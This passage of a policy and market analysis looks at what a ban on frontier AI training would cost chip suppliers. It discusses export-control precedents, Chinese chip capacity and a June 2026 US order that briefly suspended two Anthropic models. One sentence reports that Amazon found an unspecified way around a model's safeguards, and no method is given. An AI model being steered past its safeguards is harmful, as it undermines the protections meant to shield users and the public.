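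Over several years, staff and investors could leave for foreign firms even if their companies couldn't move abroad. A researcher could resign from Anthropic and join a start-up in Toronto, which would buy Nvidia's chips. Chipmakers would recover some of their sales this way, probably well before American data center landlords regained tenants. A developer might also try to move its headquarters, so lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a US company.

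### A ban that follows the chips

Aguirre's example is the broadest, covering companies based in the US, companies that do business there, and companies that use chips manufactured there. Taken literally, the last group is small, because the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI (2026) notes. To reach Nvidia's chips abroad, a law would have to apply based on the use of American technology instead of the place of manufacture. US export controls already do this through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

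The November rule is the closest existing model for such a ban. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, says the rule should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. It works as follows:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s.
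- Sites that operate as a single pool count together, so an owner can't avoid the limit by splitting the work.
- Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt, provided that the parties report it.

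A training ban could use the same method but restrict large training runs instead of Chinese customers. The size limit would suit some proposals better than others. At the sustained speed used earlier, 750 H100s would take 39 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP but more than a century to reach Aguirre's 10^27.

The legal basis is less secure than the method. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests it may have doubted that it already had that authority. A ban on foreign companies' training runs could face the same objection in court.

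Chipmakers could lose permitted sales too. Nvidia paused some orders from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia within days of the rule taking effect, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). One source called this a stopgap until the government explained how to get a licence. After a broad ban, fewer other customers would be waiting for chips, so Nvidia would be more likely to lose the sale because of such a delay.

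Chinese chips would be the main way around the ban, but there are too few of them to replace much of the lost demand. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's estimate that this is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest US site. Colossus 2 would therefore have the equivalent of almost 1.2 million H100s. China has plenty of power but too few advanced chips, and Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt.

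Horinger could still carry out a frontier training run. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, it would need about a year to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with 25 days at Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would cut the time to about seven months. A US ban on chip use might therefore not stop a determined Chinese developer from training a very large model. But at $2 an hour, all of Horinger's chips would earn only $1.4 billion a year, about 2% of the $63 billion in rent that a broad ban puts at risk.

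Huawei can't expand quickly enough to change this in the next year or two. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia sells. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of it in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

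The longer-term risk to Nvidia is that foreign buyers would want chips that Washington can't control, even for permitted work. The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% last year, Hindustan Times reports. Part of that shift is due to Beijing, which has effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200. A hospital group in Brazil, for example, has much less reason to switch from Nvidia today, but it might reconsider if a US agency could control how it used chips it had already bought.

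### The restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US has already cut off access to frontier models at short notice. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 pm and had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

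The dispute began when Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the method found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and technology leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order.

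According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 28 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use. OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request.

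Four days into the suspension, UBS argued in *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* that, in a bad case, lasting restrictions would give developers less reason to train better models and would reduce demand for computing power, about half of which goes to training. UBS thought any effect on the sector would probably be marginal unless the restrictions broadened or lasted longer than markets expected. It also doubted that the US would keep restrictions that weakened its own companies against foreign competitors.

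UBS's figure of one half fits the leading laboratories better than the whole market, so its bad case is probably too severe. If half of all demand disappeared, rents would fall by 50% at an elasticity of 1, instead of the 25% estimated for a broad ban.

UBS also warned that customers could switch to foreign models. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed by the ten most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In late 2024 their share was below 1.2%. Almost all of that rise came before the June order, so it isn't evidence of the order's effect. Such a switch would hurt Anthropic more than its suppliers, because an American cloud provider can run an open Chinese model on the same Nvidia chips.

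The suspension is poor evidence of what a training ban would cost suppliers, because it had nearly the opposite effect on chip use. It stopped Anthropic from selling its newest models but let it keep training. A broad ban would stop the training of new models and still allow sales of existing ones. The order was closer to a limit on serving, and a mild one, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only about a week and most customers could go back to the model they had used before. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter, and its long-term computing contracts didn't depend on sales of one particular model.

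It is better evidence of how quickly and widely a ban could take effect. The government needed no new law, and a rule about foreigners also shut out Americans, presumably because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups in time. A ban on US companies could likewise stop more work than its text required while lawyers decided what it covered. A developer planning to move its research abroad might have hours to comply and would need about two years to build a new site.
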